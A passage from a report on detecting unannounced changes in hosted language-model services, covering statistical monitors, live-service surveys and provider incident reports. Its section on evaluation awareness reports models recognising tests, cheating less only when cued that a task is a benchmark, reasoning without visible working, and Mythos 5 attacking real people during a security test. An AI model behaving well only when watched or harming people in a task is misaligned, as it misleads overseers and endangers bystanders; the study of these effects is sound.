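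B3IT has two practical drawbacks. Border inputs are specific to one model, so after a change the tester may have to search for new ones. The method also needs a temperature at or near 0, which users can't set on some of the newest models. At temperature 1, the shift in the earlier example would change how often an answer appears only from 50% to 50.2%.

### Measuring distances between embedded answers

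Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, needs neither logprobs nor a low temperature, and it uses the same prompts for every service. An embedding model converts each of the 800 short answers in a round into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. For each prompt, the monitor then calculates the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new vectors Y:

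E = 2 × mean |X − Y| − mean |X − X′| − mean |Y − Y′|

This is much like the distance in model equality testing, but with the signs reversed because it uses distances rather than similarities. Embeddings are also less sensitive to small differences in wording than position-by-position matching. If a model starts its answers with "Well,", every later token shifts by a place or two and the position-by-position matches disappear, but the embedding may hardly change.

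The monitor sums E over all prompts. For the permutation test, it shuffles old and new answers within each prompt, so it never mixes answers to different prompts. It then converts the p-values into e-values and accumulates them across rounds.

In Leshin and colleagues' trials, the monitor immediately flagged four changes: a switch from a Qwen model to a Llama model, an upgrade from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B, a change in the software that ran the model, and a reduction in the precision of a 14-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to 8. After each alarm, the monitor used the new behaviour as its baseline and raised no further alarms.

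Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 was a subtler change and took 18 rounds to detect. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, it raises the top token's probability only from 77% to 82%. Logprob tracking is far more sensitive to altered weights, but it would not have detected this change.

Leshin and colleagues' results show that the monitor can detect these kinds of change. But the paper doesn't report how often the monitor would miss them or raise false alarms over many repeated trials, so the results can't be ranked against the AUCs from TinyChange.

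*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test for detecting when providers secretly substitute one model for another. The test was no better than chance at distinguishing neighbouring temperatures. This is an advantage for such an audit, because the test wouldn't flag a provider that had only adjusted the temperature. The test's ability to detect quantisation depended on the model and the prompts.

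### Finite-choice questions and harmless settings

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each tends to give its own set of answers. Bruckner (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours, animals and similar items in four languages. For the typical question and model, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. When one model's answers were split in half, the halves were about ten times closer to each other than to another model's answers.

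In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues turned such preferences into a statistical test called distributional fingerprint auditing. They designed it to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and may save money by substituting a cheaper one. The same calculation can compare one service on two dates.

The auditor first sends five finite-choice questions, three in English and two in Chinese, 1,000 times each to an endpoint she trusts. She then sends each question 50 times to the relay and sorts every reply into a category, with one category for invalid replies. For each question she calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

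χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts come from pooling the replies of both endpoints, as if they were the same. The statistic gives a p-value for each question, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five:

C = mean of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(C)/π

The tangent gives small p-values a very large weight. Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their plain average is 0.44, which is not unusual, but the combined p-value is 0.005. This weighting is useful when only one question distinguishes the two models.

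Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 stood in for GLM-5.3, gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models they studied most closely, 250 requests gave the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, replacing a whole model is a far bigger change than most of those in TinyChange.

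They then changed only the model's configuration, in 26 ways, and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and configuration. About 5% of the audits should reject by chance alone.

| Kind of change | Examples | How often audits rejected the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A neutral system prompt, a slightly different temperature, a 32-token limit | Up to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5.5; often for GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash under some settings |
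| Moderate | Instructions to answer directly, in lower case or in a data format | 99% to 100% for DeepSeek Flash; varied widely for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3 |
| Large | A persona, a long irrelevant context, an instruction to pick the first option | 100% for GPT-6 Sol; 94% to 100% for GLM-5.3; usually 100% for the other two, but 0% under some settings |

These rejections are correct if the auditor is checking for any change in the service, because the distribution of answers did change. But if she is checking only for a substituted model, they are false positives, and a relay could be wrongly accused of swapping the model when it had only added a line to the system prompt.

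Miao and colleagues also try to identify the substitute by finding which model's stored answers best explain the relay's replies. In simulations, this method picked the right model 63% of the time with one reply per question and 98% of the time with five, but the right model was always among the 15 candidates. After a silent update, the new version may be one that nobody outside the company has tested, so it won't be among the auditor's candidates.

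### What the altered models leave out

The models in the TinyChange experiments had at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have, so the experiments can't establish whether the methods work as well on large models. The relay study used full-scale commercial models, but it didn't alter their weights by small, known amounts, which requires access to the weights.

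Substitutions between closely related versions of a model are probably the hardest to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested for substitution among models of up to 27 billion weights, and the most difficult substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release answered 10% of the requests, an audit of 200 requests detected it 33% of the time, and an audit of 400 detected it 62% of the time. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. A gradual rollout of an update would create much the same situation, because two similar versions would be answering requests at the same time.

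TinyChange also alters only weights, so a method's AUC doesn't predict how well it detects changes in the other layers of a hosted service. The scores depend on the benchmark's mix of alterations. Every method's average would have been lower if Chauvin and colleagues had included more alterations too small to detect.

The laboratory tests probably had less noise than real services do. The researchers imitated a busy server by mixing their test prompts with other users' prompts, which reproduces the effect of changing batches, but they didn't reproduce months of service on a changing set of machines. A threshold that separates original from altered copies in the laboratory could therefore raise many false alarms on a live endpoint.

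A test can also pass a service that has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on resold models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

### Whether a detected change matters

Either logprob tracking or B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation, but few users would notice the change. A short LoRA run might teach a model to refuse one kind of request, which could ruin the service for customers who make such requests, yet LoRA changes were the hardest to detect in the first study.

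A change to a model can alter many answers while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) examined how far developers could shrink their model, which makes simple decisions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 171 decisions, of which 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, a net loss of four correct decisions. Deleting eight layers changed 194 decisions, of which 53 went from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right, a net gain of four. Both alterations are easy to detect by comparing decisions one by one.

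Gao and colleagues tested whether their distance could roughly measure how much a change matters. They compared versions of the same models on programming problems and found that the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart although both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

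A developer who wants to know whether an update has harmed her application still needs to test it on its own tasks. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap method, logprob tracking, every hour and investigating more fully when it raises an alarm. This costs much less than running the full evaluation every day. Running the full evaluation occasionally without an alarm would still be sensible, since a monitor that checks only the first token can't detect that a model has started to cut its answers short.

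## Monitoring live services: what was found and what stays hidden

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, researchers tried logprob tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor on commercial services. All three raised alarms. But the researchers had not introduced test changes to these services themselves, so they had no list of real changes to check the alarms against, and most remain unconfirmed.

### Hourly checks at ten providers

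Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers, over more than four months. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, so the average was about twelve weeks per endpoint, or 42.8 years in total.

For each hour, the survey compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies using S, the average shift in the tokens' logprobs. It reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. The second condition is strict, because a logprob shift of 1 multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. In the earlier example, when the logit for "yes" fell from 2 to 1.8, S was only 0.11. The survey therefore counts large, sudden changes and leaves out many that the same method can detect in the laboratory.

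They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking (all endpoints) | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
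| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. The downloadable file fixes only the weights, and each host still chooses its own hardware, software and numerical precision. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect open-weight models to be more stable than closed ones.

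The imbalance between open and closed models is also smaller than it looks, because most of the tracked endpoints served open models. The three changes on closed models appear to be the ones at Azure and xAI, since the other providers' changes add up to exactly 34, the number found on open models. If every endpoint at Azure, xAI and OpenAI served a closed model, closed models had 11.3 years of tracking and about 0.3 changes a year, against 1.1 for open models. The ratio would be about four to one, compared with eleven to one in the raw counts.

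Finding no changes at OpenAI is unlikely to be luck. At the overall rate of 0.86 a year, 6.9 years of tracking would have produced about six changes, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. The data are still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year per endpoint. One of the 19 endpoints served the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Using an unrelated method, Tschisgale and Wulff put their physics question to a GPT-4o snapshot from the same month and found no lasting trend either.

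Other OpenAI models did change in that period. The GPT-5 endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested reversed its behaviour between August and October 2025, so either it was not among the 19 or the method missed it. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure, the cloud service where Microsoft manages the model.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and neither confirmed nor denied a particular change. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

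### Eight lasting changes in 23 days

B3IT needs border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probability. Its developers found at least one on 53 of 93 candidate endpoints. They recorded 50 reference answers to each prompt, then asked for three new answers a day for 23 days.

A change counted as persistent if the average distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule excludes changes in the first or last few days of monitoring and faults that the provider fixes quickly. It may also miss the mildest changes. If an update only makes each prompt settle on one of two answers that used to be about equally common, the average distance will be close to 0.5 and could fall on either side of it. A model that gives entirely new answers has a distance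 near 1.

One of the eight changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected the model's name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* suggests that a similar swap may explain two more changes, both to a DeepSeek model, one at Hyperbolic and one at Atlas Cloud. The evidence for these two is weaker because it comes from Together AI's changelog rather than from either company.

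Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey. The two studies tracked different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that services had become less stable. With only eight events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 5 per endpoint per year.

### One model at several hosts

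Leshin and colleagues used Stability Monitor to compare companies offering the same version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while nearly every round at DeepInfra triggered an alarm.

They also compared a selection of hosts over two days at the end of the month. Answers from the same host resembled each other more than they resembled answers from any other host, so the monitor could identify which company had produced a set of answers. An evaluation of Kimi K2 at one host may therefore not apply to the Kimi K2 that another host sells, and switching hosts between runs can look like a change over time.

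DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues warn that a provider may spread requests over different kinds of machine, which makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability. Suppose a host has two groups of machines with slightly different software. If one group handles 50% of the test requests in one round and 80% in the next, the distribution of answers shifts although neither group has changed. Counting each alarm as an update would be a mistake here, but a customer who needs consistent answers would still want to know about the shifts.

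Stability Monitor's website also scores how far each host's answers are from the rest. It measures the distance between one host's answers and the pooled answers of all the others, then divides it by the median host's distance, so a score of 2 means twice the median distance. The score is good for finding a single unusual host, but it may hardly change if every host adopts the same faulty update on the same day.

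The hardware switch at Parasail in December 2025 is the one alarm that Leshin and colleagues confirmed with a provider.

### Counting changes without an answer key

On live services, researchers know how many alarms a method raised, but not how many were false or how many changes it missed. If F of the 37 alarms in the logprob survey were false, and the rule caught a share r of the real changes, then

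real changes = (37 − F) / r

If 10 of the 37 alarms were false and r, the share of real changes detected, was 90%, there were 30 real changes. If none were false and r was 25%, there were 148. The true r is probably well below 100%, because the alarm rule excludes any change with S under 1.0. The number of alarms is therefore a poor estimate of the total number of changes, though it is good evidence that changes happen.

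Two changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, which supports the alarms because random noise would be unlikely to affect both. But the number of alarms is a limited measure, because a minor change counts as much as the replacement of a whole model. In one alarm at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

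A tester can estimate F and r for her own monitor by adding an endpoint that she runs herself. If she leaves the endpoint unchanged for a month, every alarm it triggers is false. If she then makes changes of known sizes, she learns which ones the monitor catches. The endpoint's outputs will probably vary less than those of a busy commercial service, so the estimate of F is likely to be too low.

### Which services the studies left out

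Logprob tracking doesn't work on the many endpoints that don't return logprobs. The survey's ten providers don't include Anthropic or Google, and one provider, Chutes, accounts for 71 of the 189 endpoints.

B3IT doesn't need logprobs, but its developers monitored mostly inexpensive services. These averaged $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, roughly a tenth of the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used for their cost estimates. When the developers later searched 131 endpoints for border inputs, they explicitly used price to select them, taking the two cheapest for each model and for each provider and dropping any that averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens.

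The study also excluded endpoints that counted a one-letter prompt as more than ten tokens. A high count probably means the provider adds its own text, such as a system prompt. Providers can easily edit such text without telling anyone, so the exclusion may have removed some of the endpoints most likely to change.

It's hard to say which way these choices bias the results. Cheap hosts have a strong reason to economise on hardware and precision, which would make their services change more often. But companies that sell their own expensive models may revise them more often, for safety or to please users. The rates also give every endpoint equal weight, although a few popular models receive most of the traffic, so they don't measure how likely a typical customer's model is to change this year.

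### What a short query can miss

Logprob tracking and B3IT test only the start of an answer, so they can miss changes that appear later. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare because most realistic updates alter parameters that also affect the first token. This assumption is reasonable for retraining or quantisation, but less convincing for changes that apply only to some requests.

A one-letter prompt such as "x" contains no long document, image or sensitive question, so the reply can stay the same even if a provider changes how its service handles 100-page contracts or which conversations a safety router diverts.

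Averaging can also hide a fault that reaches only some servers. If 10% of requests go to faulty machines, the average logprob in each window moves by only a tenth of the shift on those machines. For S to pass 1.0, the logprobs there would have to move by 10 on average, which changes a token's probability by a factor of about 22,000. A fault that affects all requests but lasts only three hours fills an eighth of a 24-hour window, so it would need an average shift of 8. A tester could instead look for individual replies with unusual logprobs, but this would raise more false alarms.

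Broader tests would cover more kinds of request, but running them costs money. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Short queries also work only if the provider accepts them. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted requests for a single token. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the new minimum would raise the cost of an hourly request from $0.14 to up to $1.72 a year, which is still very little. A much higher minimum would be a bigger obstacle, and this kind of monitoring would be impossible if providers stopped returning logprobs.

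### Changes behind hidden reasoning

Some services don't show the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. This is a problem for B3IT, which needs the first token the model produces. Its developers tried turning the reasoning off, and where that failed, they asked for a small amount of reasoning and read its first word. Neither approach worked on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, because the service hid the reasoning completely.

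The visible answer is a poor substitute because the model may have randomly sampled hundreds of tokens before the answer begins. This makes a small shift in the logits much harder to distinguish from the effects of sampling.

Reasoning can also conceal a change in how a model is inclined to behave. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, in line with readings of its internal state.

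A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Meaningless filler text in place of the reasoning appeared to hide about half as much, though this estimate is less certain. The experiment used a single small reasoning model, so larger ones may behave differently. The result is still a good reason to run safety evaluations with reasoning both on and off, since customers often reduce reasoning to save money. Outsiders can't make this comparison on models such as GPT-6 Astra, where users can't turn reasoning off.

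### Whether test traffic represents ordinary use

Black-box monitoring assumes that a service treats test requests like everyone else's. A provider might treat them differently on purpose, but this can also happen by accident, because a monitor has its own account and its own route to the service. The rule about 16 tokens shows that two routes to one model can have different limits. If test requests are treated differently, the results describe a service that ordinary customers don't receive, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

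A provider could conceal changes from auditors, which weakens any black-box audit, including a re-run of an old evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught concealing changes would hurt a provider's reputation more than merely failing to announce an update. They are probably right about large companies, but an auditor can't verify a provider's honesty from the outside.

Customers can partly check for changes using their own everyday requests. A developer can record how long the answers are and how often her program fails to read them. If those figures shift while the monitor detects nothing, the monitor is missing something that affects her.

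### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for safety evaluations, which check whether a model behaves well when it has a chance to do harm. If a hosted model's score on an unchanged safety test rises by far more than chance would explain, the service has changed, but the model may have become safer in general or only better at recognising tests.

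The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

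A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has used tools that read the model's internal state to measure something closer to action. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a safety score for that effect.

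*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model had to classify records of conversations and programming sessions as coming from evaluations or from ordinary users. The ROC AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among closed models, the newest in each developer's family always scored highest. An update to a newer model is therefore likely to improve test recognition along with other abilities, at the same point when a tester would be comparing scores. Old published tests may be especially easy to recognise, because newer models may have been trained on them.

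peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example of how large the effect can be. The test was a programming environment that tempts a model to cheat. In half of the comparison, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The table shows how often two openly released versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable cheated:

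| Prompt | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the added sentence | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

A tester who used only the second prompt would report twice the improvement of one who used only the first. Fable 5.2 may have recognised the original prompt as a test in some runs too, so even the 23 points may partly reflect that recognition rather than better conduct. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

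A model that recognises a test can also score worse, if it takes risks because it believes nothing is real. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

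Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested. A customer who has only an old score and a new one is much less able to tell which explanation is right than the company that built the models.

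The effect isn't universal. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, though Kaplan could not rule out an effect. Kaplan also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on how well a model behaves in real use.

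Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test catches only some of the cases in which the model recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones internally, but users of a hosted model can't inspect its internal state. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

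A better check is to vary how obvious the test is, as peralice did, and run both versions on both dates. If the score improves equally on the obvious and disguised versions, recognition is a less likely explanation. If it improves only on the obvious one, the tester has no good evidence that the model behaves better with real users.

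## What providers' incident reports show

Researchers who monitored live services could rarely find out what had caused an alarm. In an incident report, the provider explains the cause of a fault and gives its dates, so readers can work out whether re-running an old evaluation would have caught it.

Incident reports can't show how common faults are, because providers choose which incidents to explain and have the strongest reason to explain those that customers have already noticed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic says it doesn't typically share so much technical detail. A fault that nobody complained about would probably never have led to such a report.

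### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through its own API and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August 2025 three separate bugs entered this system within about three weeks.

| Bug | Period on Anthropic's own API | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to some requests |
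| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | From late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes went missing |

The misrouting bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

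Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Assume that the model normally gets 80% of a benchmark right and that a misrouted answer has only a 60% chance of being right. The average score then falls by 20 points times the share of requests affected. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, two independent runs would need this many questions each:

| Route and time | Requests affected | Fall in average score | Questions per run |
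|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| Anthropic's API, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.036 points | about 19 million |

Pairing the questions might halve these numbers, and a loss of 40 points per misrouted answer would cut them to about a quarter. Even so, no ordinary re-run could have found the bug in early August. A benchmark of a few hundred questions would probably have missed it even if the tester had sent every question during the worst hour.

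### Why one account is a poor sample

The table treats each request as having an independent chance of reaching the wrong server. However, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too.

In an extreme case, an account's first request would determine the route for all its requests that hour. With 16% of accounts affected, a tester who uses one account has an 84% chance of reaching only healthy servers, however many questions she asks. If her account is affected, her score drops by the full 20 points, and about 80 questions per run are enough to detect the drop. With ten independently routed accounts, she would have an 83% chance that at least one reaches the faulty servers. In early August, when 0.8% of accounts were affected, that chance would have been only 8%.

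Anthropic doesn't say how long follow-up requests kept going to the same server. If this lasted only for one conversation, a benchmark that starts a new conversation for each question would sample the servers fairly, but it would understate the harm to a programmer whose whole afternoon's work went to the wrong server.

About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had this happen repeatedly while others noticed nothing, so the complaints conflicted. On Vertex AI, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a customer there would have been right to say that nothing had changed.

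The two later bugs didn't affect the cloud services. A tester could have used this by sending the same questions to the same model through Anthropic's API and Vertex AI on the same day. A gap between the two sets of results that opened in late August would have pointed to the serving stack rather than the weights. The tester would have needed an earlier comparison as a baseline, because two routes to one model can differ permanently.

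### Faults that need a different test

The corruption bug came from a configuration error on the TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle.

This fault is much easier to find by looking for the odd characters than by comparing scores. An unchanged model almost never produces them in reply to a plain English question, so even one is suspicious. If one answer in 1,000 contains them, 3,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Detecting the fault by comparing average scores would take more than 60 million questions per run, if each corrupted answer again loses 20 points. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The bug lasted four days on the Opus models, so a weekly test had only a slightly better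 than even chance of running during that time.

The third bug had a longer history. Before drawing a token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable ones. Claude is too large for one chip, so on TPUs the software must rank probabilities stored across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different steps ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

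In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

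Logprob tracking might miss a fault like this, since a model's probabilities can be correct even when the software selects the wrong token. A text check at temperature 0 is more likely to catch it if the tester uses prompts for which one token is clearly the most probable, because any other answer would show that something had gone wrong. The fault depended on batch size, so the tester should spread requests over busy and quiet hours.

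Anthropic's own tests included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The company says these tests missed the problems partly because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message, correct the line and pass the task, so its pass rate can stay the same even though it has become worse to work with. Recording the number of steps or tokens per task would reveal some of this extra work.

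Privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the load-balancing one. Outsiders who re-run old evaluations already test the production systems, because their requests take the same route as other customers'.

### Changes to Claude Code that left the API alone

In spring 2026 Anthropic investigated more complaints, this time about Claude Code. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces them to three changes in the product layer. The API was not affected, so re-running an evaluation through it would not have detected the changes, however many questions the evaluation included.

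| Change | In force, 2026 | What a re-run had to include |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code with its effort setting left at the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | A session left idle for over an hour and then resumed |
| System-prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Claude Code's current system prompt, and thousands of tasks |

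Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers. More thinking generally gives better answers but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had performed only slightly worse.

Anthropic announced and explained the lower default in a dialog box inside Claude Code, and according to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said the changelog listed it too. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, defended the change on the discussion site Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. One customer replied that he had learned of it only when output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day's work.

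It is useful to test both at a fixed effort setting and at the default. A script that always requests high effort would have shown no difference in March, while one that left the setting alone would have measured what most customers were getting, since most kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

The second change caused a fault that benchmarks were unlikely to reveal. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude still worked but became forgetful and repetitive.

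Benchmark tasks normally run without an hour's pause, but real users take breaks. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 paused sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. To catch the bug, a tester would have had to pause half of her tasks for over an hour, resume them, and compare their results with those of the uninterrupted tasks.

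Discarding a model's past reasoning can hurt its performance a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings in the program around the model, so that it kept the model's past reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting off their oldest parts. The result doesn't show how much Claude Code users lost, because it combines the effects of both changes and those users were doing quite different work.

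Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Even after the complaints, finding the cause took more than a week.

The bug also stopped the system from reusing work it had saved from the previous request, because removing the reasoning changed the start of every request. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Customers who compared their token counts for similar jobs might have noticed the change without grading any answers.

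### A 3% drop from one line

The last of the three changes was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were. The worst result out of many will look bad partly by chance, though this is less likely to happen for two models at once.

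Outsiders were unlikely to detect a drop of that size in the four days the line was in force. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and its score falls from 50% to 47%, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,350 tasks on each side of the change, or 87 days of testing before it and 87 after.

Unannounced changes also affect published benchmark scores. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to publish scores achieved with one prompt and then change the prompt. The article also reports complaints that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A score for Claude Code may therefore depend on how often it delegates to Haiku, even if the tester chose Opus.

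### What 6,852 session files recorded

Three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, one customer had collected far more data than most outside testers ever have. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which benvanik (2026) posted on GitHub, covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file. InfoQ and LeadDev attribute the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to a note in the GitHub copy, Claude produced the text from the poster's data.

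The main finding is that Claude increasingly edited files without studying them first:

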